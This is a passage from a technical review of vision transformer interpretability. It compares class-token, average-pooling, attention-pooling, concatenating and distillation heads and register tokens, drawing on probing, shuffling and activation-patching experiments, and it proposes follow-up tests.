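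*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The patches whose features correlated most strongly with the class token were mainly in the background. Masking these patches in the input image, up to 70% of all patches, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. The paper attributes this to information about the object spreading into background tokens, which are more numerous in most photographs. If so, a heat map of similarity to the class token would show where information about the object ended up, including many patches that contributed little to the prediction.

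Vilas and colleagues also measured how often the top class in a token's residual stream matched the one that the layer's MLP had just written. This match peaked in or near the second-to-last layer in the class-token models, and in the last layer in the average-pooling model. The head's design could explain the difference. With a class-token head, nothing that the last MLP writes into a patch token can reach the output, so the second-to-last layer is the last one where a patch's MLP can contribute. With average pooling, the last layer's MLP can still contribute through the patch tokens. The comparison includes only one average-pooling model, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the head's design.

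### Gradual accumulation or late collection

The class token may gradually accumulate the answer for the head to read, or the patch tokens may hold the evidence until the class token collects it near the end. The rising probe accuracy in *Lab Note* shows only what the class token stores, so it doesn't establish the first account.

The best evidence for accumulation comes from *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* by Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026). They trained a simpler substitute for the MLPs in CLIP, whose original head reads the class token. The substitute reconstructs each MLP's output as a sum of contributions from features at the same layer and all earlier ones. Most of the sum came from the same layer for patch tokens, but it came from many layers for the class token in the last layer, with several early layers contributing at least as much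 as the last.

Chatzoudis and colleagues then put the reconstructed output into the last layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and removed parts of the sum. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.9% when they dropped the most important source layer for each picture. Accuracy stayed at 80.5% when they kept only the top four of 12 layers.

These results are weaker evidence for accumulation than they may seem. The substitute learns to predict the last MLP's output from earlier features, much as a probe does, and a feature can predict an output without causing it. Dropping a source layer removes a term from the substitute's sum but does not change the model's own early layers. The method also covers only the MLPs, whereas the class token collects information from the patches through attention.

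Most of the evidence for late collection comes from interventions in the model itself, and it isn't limited to one architecture or training method. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ran four 24-layer models on a blank image and copied in the activations of a few patches from a real photograph. The class token could therefore get information about the photograph only through those patches. They used the resulting score for the correct class to measure the patches' importance.

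On a standard test that reveals or deletes pixels in order of importance, this measure scored 30.8 for ViT-L/16, and the best of nine other methods scored 22.8. It worked best when Izadi and colleagues copied activations from roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and blocks of nine neighbouring patches did better than single ones. Copying the last layers too made the measure less accurate, which Izadi and colleagues attribute to late mixing that fills each patch token with information from elsewhere in the picture. The decline therefore means only that the class information in late patch tokens is less specific to their own location, not that it is missing.

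Probes on a larger CLIP model also suggest that the class token collects information late. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that in the middle layers, the average of ordinary patch tokens classified ImageNet pictures better than the class token did. The class token overtook it only in the last layers. In the final layers, a few outlier patch tokens draw attention away from the rest. Replacing these outliers with neighbouring tokens raised the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right picture first from 35.3% to 37.5%. Changing the patches this late can help only if the class token is still collecting information from them.

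The two accounts are compatible if they describe different things. Label information builds up in the class token, and in the middle layers the token partly relies on what it already holds. But the patches hold the same information, and in the last layers the class token collects enough of it to override its earlier contents. Late collection has stronger support as the source of the final answer in ordinary image classification. Shuffling and isolation can't show how much the token's early contents contribute when the model runs normally. A more direct test would block the class token's attention to the patches in the last few layers. Accuracy would hold steady if the token had already accumulated the answer.

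### Designs that separate the two kinds of token

If the class token collects information late in the network, a model should be able to do without it in the early layers. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, tested this by training a 12-layer DeiT-Small with the class token inserted at different depths. With the token present from the start, ImageNet accuracy was 79.9%. Inserting it after two, four or eight layers gave 80.0%, after ten layers 80.5%, and after eleven 80.3%. Average pooling, with no class token, also gave 80.3%. These differences are small, but removing the class token from most of the network did not reduce accuracy.

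Touvron and colleagues expected a benefit because, in a standard vision transformer, the same weights must both direct attention among the patches and summarise the picture for the classifier, aims they considered contradictory. Their CaiT design assigns the two jobs to different layers. The patches first pass through ordinary layers without a class token. The class token then enters for a final stage, usually two layers, which updates only the class token as it attends to the patches. With ten ordinary layers and two final ones, accuracy was 80.3%, with about 13% less computation than the original. With twelve ordinary layers and two final ones, accuracy was 80.8%.

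CaiT builds in what other class-token models appear to learn. It has no class token before the final stage, so any evidence for the answer must be in the patch tokens. Those tokens stay fixed during the final stage, so the class token can't pass information back to them. Any label information that a probe finds in a CaiT patch token must therefore have been there before the class token read that patch. In a standard model, a late patch token may also hold label information that arrived after the class token had stopped using that patch.

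*EDIT* (2025) also proposes an encoder-decoder design and argues that attention from the patches to the class token may be unnecessary or even harmful. When Vilas and colleagues removed this attention in ViT-B/32, the patches formed equally identifiable class representations, which supports the claim that it is unnecessary, at least for that model.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, kept the class token from the start but gave it some weights of its own. They had noticed that trained models already separate the class token from the patch tokens. Just before attention, layer normalisation reduces the similarity between the class token and the patches to around zero or below, while the patches remain similar to one another. This happens because class and patch tokens have large values in different dimensions, which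 the normalisation layer scales differently.

In a large DINOv2 model, giving the class token and the patch tokens separate normalisation weights added only 0.05% to the parameter count. This raised the average score for labelling image regions from 64.5 to 65.6, while accuracy in classifying whole images fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Adding separate query, key and value weights in the first third of the layers brought the region score to 66.6 and classification accuracy to 85.2%. The separation mainly improved the patch tokens. Giving the class token its own weights improved the region score when done throughout the first half of the model, but not when done in the second half.

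The presence of an early class token can therefore affect what the patches learn, even though the answer may not depend on the label information in it. A comparison with CaiT also suggests this. When Marouani and colleagues trained the CaiT design with DINOv2's method, which applies losses to both kinds of token, classification accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.0%, and the score on one region-labelling benchmark fell from 45.7 to 43.5. The classification gap nearly closed, to 85.2% against 85.4%, when both models had extra learned keys and values to attend to. This may be because the early class token serves as a shared workspace for the patches, a role that register tokens can also fill.

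The training loss can also change when the class token collects information from the patches. In *A Simple Romance Between Multi-Exit Vision Transformer and Token Reduction*, Liu and colleagues added classification losses at intermediate layers, so the class token had to support a prediction well before the final layer. As a result, it gathered task information from the patches even in early layers, and its attention there became a better guide to which patches the model could discard. Late collection is therefore typical of models trained with a loss only at the final layer. Researchers who use probing or activation patching on a model with intermediate losses should expect the class token to matter earlier.

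## Vision models that average or pool patch tokens

An average-pooling head receives only the mean of the patch tokens, so the tokens could all encode the same conclusion, or each could encode a different piece of the evidence. Both occur, depending on how the model was trained.

### The same architecture with two readouts

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained some vision transformers with a class token and others without one, where the head received the mean of the final patch tokens. The training settings were the same except that the models with average pooling used a lower initial learning rate.

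They first tested how closely a final token still follows the patch it came from. For one token, they computed how similar each pair of pictures was according to that token's activation. They then did the same using only the pixels at one location. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables of similarities, K′ and L′, after centring them:

CKA = ⟨K′, L′⟩ / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖)

A high score means that images that look alike at a location also have similar activations at that location's token. In the class-token model, interior tokens matched their own patches best, even after the last layer. Edge tokens also matched other edge patches. With average pooling, tokens matched their own patches much less closely.

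Raghu and colleagues used ten ImageNet images per class to fit linear probes to single tokens in two ViT-B/32 models, one that classifies from a class token and one that classifies from the average of its patch tokens. Halfway through the network, probes on patch tokens were at most about 10% accurate in both models. After the last layer, they were still only about 6 to 12% accurate in the class-token model, depending on the token's position, but 57 to 58% accurate in the average-pooling model, where a probe on one patch token did almost as well as a probe on the mean of all of them.

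The head would give the same answer if the evidence were divided among the tokens, so it doesn't require this redundancy. But average pooling sends every final token the same gradient, which may push them all towards the same content. In a class-token model, Raghu and colleagues found that the second half of the network mostly rewrites the class token and changes the patch tokens relatively little. This could explain why the patch tokens stay local.

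The learning rate is a possible confounder, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already attributed an accuracy gap between the two readouts entirely to it. CKA and probes also measure only what the tokens store, and Raghu and colleagues did not test whether swapping tokens changed the answer. The effect of changing tokens can be partly predicted for the average-pooling model, because it weights every final token equally. If the tokens are nearly interchangeable, removing a few should barely change the mean.

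The readout can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) trained the smallest DeiT model with average pooling instead of a class token. Accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed, going from 72.2% to 72.4%, but accuracy on adversarial pictures rose from 22.3% to 28.4%. The attack shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. We would expect lower sensitivity to many small changes from the bound for average pooling, but this attack takes only one step, and stronger ones might narrow the difference.

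Vilas and colleagues found that late MLP layers in their class-token models contained weight vectors that closely resembled the head's vectors for individual classes. The most active weight vectors in the second-to-last MLP matched the correct class more often when the model classified the picture correctly. The one average-pooling model showed neither pattern, and they suggest that it spreads each class over many weight vectors.

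### Conflicting evidence on class-token models

Ghiasi and colleagues dispute the claim that patches in class-token models stay local to the end. When their ViT-B/16's own head read a single patch token from the last layer, it was right about 76% of the time, far above the 6 to 12% from Raghu and colleagues' probes. Both figures describe tokens after the last layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. The two groups agree that patches stay local in the earlier layers.

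Patch size explains little of the gap either. Raghu and colleagues probed a ViT-B/32, whose patches cover four times the area of those in a ViT-B/16. But when Vilas and colleagues applied each model's own head to its final patch tokens, the share of tokens for which the correct class ranked first differed by only about six percentage points between the two models.

The type of probe could matter more, because a probe trained on ten pictures per class has to find the class signal among everything else that varies in the token, including the details of its own patch, while the model's own head already has the right directions. CKA has a similar weakness because it mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. A token could therefore vary mostly with its own patch and still encode the class in a few other directions. However, when Vilas and colleagues repeated the ten-picture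 probes on their ViT-B/32, the probes outperformed the model's own head in some of the inner layers, so few-shot probes can evidently find class information in patches, at least in that model.

The training data also differed. The other two groups tested models whose heads already output ImageNet classes, while Raghu and colleagues' models were trained on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset with its own labels. Training on ImageNet may have put information about its classes into the patch tokens, through the weights that all positions share. This seems to me the most likely explanation, but testing it would require applying both methods to one model before and after fine-tuning.

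Few-shot probes and the model's own head give conflicting results only on class-token models. With average pooling, both recovered the class from single tokens more than half the time. Class-token models also differ from one another, as Schaffer and colleagues showed by comparing ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16, so a result from one may not hold for another.

### Average pooling as multi-instance learning

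Karjauv uses the equality between pooled and per-token scores to describe average-pooling classifiers as multi-instance learners. In multi-instance learning, each training example is a bag of instances, and only the bag has a label. Here the image is the bag, the cells of the final grid are the instances, and averaging combines them.

Class activation maps, an older method for showing where a classifier finds its evidence, rely on the same equality. If w_c is the head's weight vector for class c, the value of the map at cell i is

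M_c(i) = w_c · h_i

A class activation map covers a single class c, and the logit for c is the mean of the map plus a constant. Karjauv instead applies the whole head to each cell and records which class scores highest there.

In these models, cell i adds exactly M_c(i)/N to the logit for class c. The head therefore uses any class evidence that it can read from a cell after the last layer. A separately trained probe could still find information there that the head does not use.

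Karjauv tested five ImageNet classifiers: three convolutional networks, Swin and MaxViT. The correct class ranked first in at least one cell on the object in about 94% or more of the images. The share of object cells where it ranked first ranged from 34% in ResNet-50 to 77% in MaxViT. Covering the background changed these shares by less than two percentage points, so the object alone was enough to produce them.

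Individual cells can also rank the right class first when the overall answer is wrong. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, MaxViT was right 23% of the time, but at least one cell ranked the correct class first in 57% of pictures. Karjauv concludes that many errors arise in the averaging. The comparison favors the cells, however, because a 7 by 7 grid can produce up to 49 different answers. MaxViT's top five answers for the whole picture included the correct class not much less often, in 49% of cases.

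A synthetic experiment tested whether a model can learn local evidence from incomplete labels. Each picture contained three to five shapes from 20 classes but was labelled with only one of them, chosen at random. Even a model that recognises every shape can only guess which one was chosen, so its expected accuracy is (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/3, or about 26%. A convolutional network and a small vision transformer both reached roughly this accuracy. The convolutional network nevertheless gave a correct class in 94% of the cells containing shapes, and the transformer did so in 63%. With longer training, the transformer's figure fell to 35.5%, which Karjauv attributes to a training recipe that was not tuned for transformers. The drop also means that the location of the evidence can shift during training while the readout stays the same.

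In further controls, Karjauv trained two networks with either a linear or a three-layer head after the average, and applied a pretrained class-token model's head to that model's patch tokens.

| Model and readout | Accuracy on whole pictures | Object cells with the correct class first | Pictures with the correct class first in a background cell | The same with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
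| ResNet-18, average, linear head | 70.5% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| ResNet-18, average, three-layer head | 71.4% | 16.3% | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S/32, average, linear head | 70.3% | 49.7% | 71.9% | 22.1% |
| ViT-S/32, average, three-layer head | 70.1% | 47.4% | 70.2% | 21.9% |
| ViT-B/16, class token | 75.7% | 72.7% | 86.2% | 24.4% |

With a non-linear head, the cell scores no longer add up to the answer. In ResNet-18, most object cells also no longer gave the correct class, though accuracy on whole pictures rose slightly. Karjauv suggests that the three-layer head relies on combinations of features that exist only after pooling, such as an ear from one cell and a tail from another. The transformer's results changed little, probably because attention had already combined such features within each token.

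The class-token model has the best map in the table, but its head takes no input from these cells, so their scores don't contribute to the answer. A map like this can therefore look the same whether or not the cells affect the decision. The map's high score is consistent with Ghiasi and colleagues' result.

Results from pictures with covered objects need caution because the cover itself can change the scores. In one picture of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled the surrounding cells "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider, some of these cells switched to "garden spider". The same happened when an image generator had first removed the spider, so that the cover hid only empty web. This single example suggests that background scores in a covered picture do not always come from the scene.

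Pretraining also affects where evidence appears under the same readout. Karjauv fitted linear heads to the averaged features of frozen models, using MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. DINOv2 gave the correct class in 69% of object cells, compared with only 16% for the original DINO, an earlier self-supervised model, although their accuracy on whole pictures was similar (48% and 44%). In 91% of pictures, the original DINO gave the correct class somewhere outside the object.

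### Information that appears only in the average

Since the head needs only the mean to be informative, single tokens may reveal almost nothing. Yamada (2026), in *SiamJEPA*, reports an extreme case in a model that learns without labels by predicting the activations that a second copy of the network computes for hidden patches. Yamada fitted a linear probe to the mean of all 196 final patch tokens, then gave the same probe a single token chosen at random. In one variant, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 1.8%.

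The other variants changed the training but kept the readout. A stronger loss made the model produce consistent summaries from different parts of a picture. Shuffling the teacher's patch tokens prevented the model from relying on location to predict them. Another variant shuffled the tokens for only the first 200 epochs.

| Training | Mean of 196 tokens | One token | Original position recovered from one token |
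|---|---|---|---|
| Weak consistency loss | 68.2% | 1.8% | Not reported |
| Stronger consistency loss | 65.2% | 30.0% | 93.5% |
| Stronger loss, shuffled teacher | 71.1% | 54.2% | 18.6% |
| Stronger loss, shuffling stopped partway | 73.3% | 22.9% | 75.5% |

The most accurate model overall had less class information in a single token than two of the others, so testing tokens one at a time would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Applying the probe to the mean of 16 tokens instead of one raised its accuracy on this model to 70.1%.

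Yamada's explanation for the 1.8% is that each token has a large component that depends on its position, and that these components cancel in the mean. Suppose the final token at position i is

h_i = s + p_i

where s holds the class and is the same at every position, and the position components p_i sum to zero. The mean is then exactly s. A probe trained on means has never had to deal with p_i, so it fails when it receives a single h_i. Yet the class is fully present in every token, and a probe trained at one position could learn to subtract p_i.

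Alternatively, each token could hold only weak evidence. If the class signal has size 1 and independent noise has size 10, no probe could do well on a single token, but averaging 196 tokens reduces the noise by a factor of 14, to about 0.7. Yamada's test does not distinguish between these explanations, and Yamada advises treating the single-token figures as a ranking of the models. Training a new probe on single tokens at each position would help to tell the two explanations apart.

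These results come from probes fitted to frozen models, so they don't show what a jointly trained average-pooling head would produce. They do show that probes can score well on the mean of the tokens even when they score poorly on every token separately. Raghu and colleagues' class-token model may be a milder example. Probes on its individual patches performed poorly, but until the last several layers, a probe on the mean of its tokens performed as well as one on the class token.

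### Attention pooling

The single-query attention pooling described earlier produces one set of weights, but many models compute several. If α_ij is the weight of token i in set j, and V_j is a learned matrix, each set produces one part of the final vector:

y_j = Σ_i α_ij V_j h_i

The head takes the concatenated parts y_1 to y_M as input. If the weights α_ij stay fixed, changing token i by Δh changes part j by α_ij V_j Δh. A patch can therefore dominate one part and barely affect the others, so averaging its weights over the sets can hide its influence on that part.

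*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many such readouts on frozen models. They differ mainly in where the query comes from. AIM learns a fixed query, while SimPool computes one from the mean of the image's patch tokens, so its query varies with the image. V-JEPA passes the pooled vector through an MLP, so the output is no longer a sum of contributions from individual tokens. The comparison also includes the final stage of CaiT, in which a class token collects information from patch tokens that stay fixed.

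The paper's own design learns one query per set of attention weights and compares it directly with the tokens, without transforming them into keys. For vectors of length 768 and 12 sets of weights, computing the attention takes 9,216 parameters, compared with about 590,000 for the standard version with learned queries. The design consistently outperformed linear probes on the class token or the plain mean. The paper argues that such probes underestimate models trained to predict or reconstruct patches, because nothing in that training requires a single token to summarise the picture. Sets of weights that focused more sharply on the object contributed more to accuracy, and different sets covered different parts of it.

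Learned weights are not always needed. In Ennadir and colleagues' tests on frozen models, a learned weighted average was competitive across vision tasks. On a Swin model, which has no class token, the plain mean was the best readout without learned weights. *Scaling Vision Transformers* instead trained the different heads jointly with the model. It compared the heads' accuracy but not where the models stored or used the evidence.

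Karjauv compared two frozen CLIP models, a ResNet-50 trained with attention pooling and a ConvNeXt trained with average pooling, by fitting a new linear head to the plain average of each model's cell features. Both classified whole pictures about equally well, but the correct class ranked first somewhere on the object in 51% of pictures for the ResNet-50 and 89% for the ConvNeXt. Training with attention pooling may allow a model to leave most object cells without readable class evidence. But the networks also differ in architecture, so the pooling method may not be the cause.

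### A patch-reading head added to CLIP

CLIP's original head reads the class token. For the shuffling test in *Lab Note*, the researcher kept the model frozen and trained a new linear classifier on the mean of its patch tokens. Shuffling the class tokens then had little effect on accuracy at any layer.

After the last layer, this result follows from the architecture. In earlier layers, the patches could have used information from the class token through attention, so the small effect there is a learned property of CLIP. It matches what Vilas and colleagues found when they blocked this attention in ViT-B/32.

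The new head, which reads the final patch tokens, had poor accuracy, and a probe on the final class token outperformed it. This may be because CLIP's training gives a direct signal to the final class token but not to the final patches. After the readout was swapped, the class token no longer had any causal effect on the classifier's output, though it still held the same information.

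## Heads that concatenate or average several sources

Giving CLIP a head that reads only the patches removed the class token's influence on the answer. Other heads read both the class token and the patches, or read two special tokens. Either source alone may be enough for these heads to give the right answer, or both may be necessary.

### Two ways to write the same function

Let c be the final class token and m the mean of the final patch tokens. A concatenating head puts the two vectors end to end and applies one linear layer:

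logits = W [c; m] + b = W_c c + W_m m + b

W_c is the block of weights that multiplies c, and W_m is the block that multiplies m. An averaging design instead gives each source its own linear head and takes the mean of the two sets of logits:

logits = ½ (A c + a) + ½ (B m + e)

Setting W_c = A/2, W_m = B/2 and b = (a + e)/2 turns the averaging formula into the concatenating one, and doubling W_c, W_m and b reverses the conversion. The two designs can therefore compute the same functions, and both add the contributions of the two sources. If a model with a concatenating head behaves differently from a model with averaged heads, the difference must come from how they were trained.

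The factor of ½ has a small effect on training even when both designs use the same loss. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient for A is half the gradient for W_c, and a given change in A moves the logits half as far. The averaged weights therefore learn a quarter as fast, which a higher learning rate can correct. The difference is much larger when each of the averaged heads has its own loss, as in DeiT.

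### DeiT's distillation token

DeiT learns partly from a teacher, an older convolutional network that classifies 82.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Besides the class token, it has a distillation token, which exchanges information with the other tokens through attention in every layer. Writing t for its final state, the training loss is

L = ½ CE(A c + a, y) + ½ CE(B t + e, y_t)

where y is the true label, y_t is the class that the teacher ranks first, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the head gives its target class a low probability.

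In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, each of the trained model's two heads works almost as well alone as both do together. The base model's accuracy is 83.0% with the class head, 83.1% with the distillation head and 83.4% with both. In the smallest model, the distillation head alone (74.6%) does slightly better than both together (74.5%). Using both heads adds only 0.3 to 0.4 points in the base model, although the paper describes the two tokens as complementary.

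The teacher's labels seem to keep the tokens apart. The tokens' cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rises through the network to 0.93 in the last layer. When the researchers trained a model with two class tokens and the same target for both, the tokens ended up nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.999, and the extra token did not improve accuracy.

The paper adds the two heads' probabilities, but common implementations of DeiT average their logits instead. Hugging Face's *DeiT* documentation defines the output this way, and OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.heads.deit_head* computes the same average. Only averaging the logits is equivalent to using a concatenating head. *Lab Note* loaded the model under its Hugging Face name, so its DeiT results probably come from averaged logits.

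*To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (Webb, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) explains that averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one. One head can then nearly rule out a class by giving it a probability close to zero. With two heads and two classes, averaging logits and averaging probabilities always pick the same winner, but with three classes they can disagree. Suppose one head gives the classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and the other gives 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79. The average probability is highest for the first class, at 0.455. Averaging the logits puts the second class first, because neither head gives it a very low probability.

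The choice of rule can rarely matter in DeiT, because both rules rank the same class first whenever the two heads do, and the heads disagreed on only 5.0% of images in the paper's tests. When they disagreed, the combined prediction matched the distillation head's more often than the class head's.

### Separate losses and a joint loss

DeiT's separate losses push each token to produce a full answer without help. A single loss on the combined output does not. Webb and colleagues study a mixture of the two, in which λ = 0 means entirely separate losses and λ = 1 means one joint loss. For two sources with the same target and averaged logits, the gradient at source j's logits is

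½ [(1 − λ) p_j + λ p̄ − y]

Here p_j is the set of probabilities computed from source j alone, p̄ is the set computed from the averaged logits, and y has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Separate losses keep training each source until its own probabilities match the label, whereas a joint loss gives both sources the same signal, which fades once the combined answer is right, even if one source contributes nothing.

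For example, two models might each average two heads to choose between two classes. In the first model, each head gives the correct class a logit 4 higher than the wrong class. In the second, one head gives it a logit 8 higher and the other gives both classes equal logits.

| | Leads of 4 and 4 | Leads of 8 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined lead for the right class | 4 | 4 |
| Joint loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
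| Mean of the separate losses | 0.018 | 0.347 |
| Combined lead without the first head | 2 | 0 |
| Combined lead if the first head favours the wrong class equally strongly | 0 | −4 |

The joint loss is the same whether each head is sufficient on its own or the sources divide the classification between them, for example with one separating animals from vehicles and the other separating cats from dogs. It therefore allows this division but does not favour it, whereas separate losses strongly favour the model in which each head is sufficient.

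The last two rows also help interpret experiments that shuffle class tokens between pictures. In the model with two equal leads, removing one head lowers the probability of the right class from 98% to 88% but doesn't change the answer. Replacing that head with one that favours the wrong class by 4 leaves a tie. Shuffling resembles replacement because it supplies evidence for another picture's label. Accuracy can therefore fall after shuffling because the sources conflict, even when the remaining source would have been enough alone.

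### What joint training does in ensembles

The best evidence on the two kinds of loss comes from ensembles, which are groups of separate networks whose outputs are averaged. Webb and colleagues trained 256 tiny networks to classify pictures of clothing. With separate losses, the ensemble had an error rate of 16.3%, and they could drop many networks at test time without much harm to accuracy. A joint loss brought the error close to the 10.2% of one large network of the same total size, but accuracy then fell quickly as they dropped networks. Setting λ = 0.99 added a small amount of separate training, which made the networks less dependent on one another. The ensemble was then as accurate as under the joint loss and kept that accuracy with more than half of its networks removed.

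In ensembles of larger networks, by contrast, one network learned to classify well under a joint loss while the rest performed poorly, much like the leads of 8 and 0 in the table. An ensemble of four such networks had an error of 22.1% with a joint loss and 17.8% with separate losses. The network that was ahead after three passes through the training data dominated at the end.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found another way that jointly trained members come to depend on one another. If one member adds a constant k to its output and another subtracts k, the average is unchanged, but removing either member exposes the other's offset. In jointly trained ensembles on four regression datasets, such constant offsets typically accounted for around half of the measured variation between members. Joint training also lowered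 accuracy on ImageNet, from 68.1% to 62.7% for five ResNet-18 networks. Those ImageNet ensembles averaged probabilities rather than logits, so the problem isn't specific to one averaging rule.

The same offsets could arise in a concatenating head. If W_m m is large on average and W_c c compensates for it, setting m to zero removes that average contribution along with everything specific to the picture. Accuracy might then fall even if m held little information that the head needed. Mean ablation avoids this problem because it keeps the average contribution.

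These results come from separate networks, which share no weights and can't exchange information, so they don't transfer directly to two tokens in one transformer. A class token and a patch average come from the same layers and influence each other through attention, so both may hold the answer even when the loss doesn't require it. Knowing that both hold it doesn't show how much the head depends on each, because the head can divide its weights between two sources that hold the same information.

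### Switching off one source in DINOv2 and DeiT

The shuffling experiment in *Lab Note* tested one model of each design. For DINOv2, the researcher fitted a linear head to the class token concatenated with the patch average. For distilled DeiT, the head averaged the outputs from the class and distillation tokens. The researcher shuffled class tokens at each layer in turn and measured accuracy with the complete head and again with its second source switched off.

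Switching off the patch average lowered DINOv2's accuracy by roughly the same amount wherever the shuffle took place, though the drop was somewhat larger in the later layers. In DeiT, switching off the distillation token made a difference only when the shuffle took place in the later layers. The researcher suggests that concatenating and averaging may explain this contrast, but did not test the idea.

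The architecture partly explains the difference in the later layers. A head that reads only the class token drops to chance after a shuffle at the last layer, so when a head also reads a second source, any accuracy above chance must come from that source.

The early layers are more informative. Shuffling at those layers hardly affects either model, so the gap between the two measurements shows roughly what the second source adds under normal conditions. This gap should be very small for DeiT, because its class head had a separate loss and learned to classify alone. The DINOv2 head was fitted to both sources together, so W_c was never trained to predict well without W_m.

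DINOv2's class token may therefore hold the label information despite the constant loss. The new heads that Schaffer and colleagues fitted to that token alone lost at most one percentage point. Any part of the gap in *Lab Note* above one point reflects the weights of one particular head. From the experiment with randomly drawn class tokens, lrast (2026) concluded in *lab notes* that the patches also appear to hold the class token's label information. DINOv2 may thus store the label redundantly while the fitted head still depends on both sources.

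*A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by evaluating a frozen model with the class token alone and with the class token and patch average concatenated. Comparing the two heads, each fitted to its own input, measures what the patch average adds to the available information. Switching off half of one fitted head instead measures how much that head relies on that half.

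### Separating the possible causes

DINOv2 and DeiT differ in much more than the form of their heads. DINOv2 learned without labels from a large image collection, while DeiT learned from ImageNet labels and a teacher model. DeiT's heads were trained together with the rest of the model, whereas DINOv2's head was added to a frozen model. The second source is a patch average in DINOv2 and a distillation token in DeiT. Any of these differences, or the choice between separate losses and a joint loss, could produce the contrast in *Lab Note*.

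A first test on frozen models would take little compute. A researcher could take one set of DINOv2 features and fit a concatenating head with a joint loss, a pair of averaged heads with a joint loss, and a pair of averaged heads with separate losses. All three should start from the same function and use the same pictures and labels, with learning rates adjusted for the factor of ½. By the algebra, the concatenating head and the averaged pair with a joint loss should behave alike. If the early gap shrinks only under separate losses, the loss explains the gap, rather than concatenation itself.

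The researcher could then fit the same three heads to a frozen DeiT, using the true label as the target throughout. A gap that depends on the loss in both models would support the same explanation. If the gap appears only in DINOv2, and does so under every loss, the likelier cause would be DINOv2's pretraining or its use of a patch average. Repeating the DeiT fits with the patch average in place of the distillation token would help separate those two causes.

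Fitting heads to frozen models can't show whether a loss changes what the tokens hold. *DINOv2* (2023) reports only modest gains in accuracy from fine-tuning the whole model, but evidence could move between tokens without changing accuracy much. Testing this requires training several models from scratch with the same two sources, varying only λ. The researcher would then switch off the second source and fit a new head to the class token alone. If the new head recovers the lost accuracy, the class token still holds the answer and only the original head depended on both sources. If it doesn't, joint training has left part of the answer out of the class token or stored it there in a form that a linear head can't read.

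The notebooks for the shuffling experiments in lrast's *Investigations into the information content and causal impact of CLS tokens* are public, but some of the smaller results have no script to reproduce them. A new version should also try mean ablation of the second source to rule out constant offsets.

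## Register tokens and other tokens the head never reads

Some vision transformers have register tokens, which correspond to no part of the picture. They start as learned vectors, identical for every picture, and exchange information with the other tokens through attention in each layer. The model discards them after the last layer, so the head never reads them. Changing a register's final activation therefore cannot change the answer, and a register can affect the answer only through information that other tokens take from it by attention.

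### High-norm patches

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced registers to remove outlier tokens from large vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, about 2% of the final patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These outliers emerged around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of the six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They mostly appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background, where the model loses little by overwriting a patch's own content.

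Probes suggested that the model overwrites local information in outlier tokens. A linear probe recovered a normal patch token's position 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Outliers were better for predicting the class of the whole image. On photographs of aircraft types, a probe on a single outlier was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal patch and 87.3% for the class token. The gap between outliers and normal patches was much smaller on ImageNet (69.0% against 65.8%). Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

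They then trained models with extra tokens, called registers, for this purpose. The outlier patches disappeared, and only the registers had high norms. Adding four registers increased computation by less than 2%. The stored information also moved to the registers. On the aircraft photographs, a probe on the register of a one-register model reached 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for outlier patches in a model without registers. Performance improved most on tasks that rely on individual patches. A method for finding objects without labels located them correctly in 55.4% of pictures, up from 35.3%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%.

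DINOv2's official head reads the patch average as well as the class token, so registers move this information from tokens that the head reads to tokens that it doesn't. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) fitted new heads that also read the registers, to test whether the missing information would improve accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base-size model and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one. The class token and patch average apparently already supply what the registers could add.

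Baxevanakis and colleagues also found high-norm patches in some small models, so model size alone doesn't explain them. In DINOv2's large model, they found patches that attracted heavy attention without having a high norm. This may be because they measured norms after the last layer, where the outliers' norms drop in this model, according to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025).

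Registers do not return all the information about an object to the object's own patches. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box. The rate was 42.7% of pictures for a vision transformer without registers and 41.5% for one with them.

### Registers without retraining

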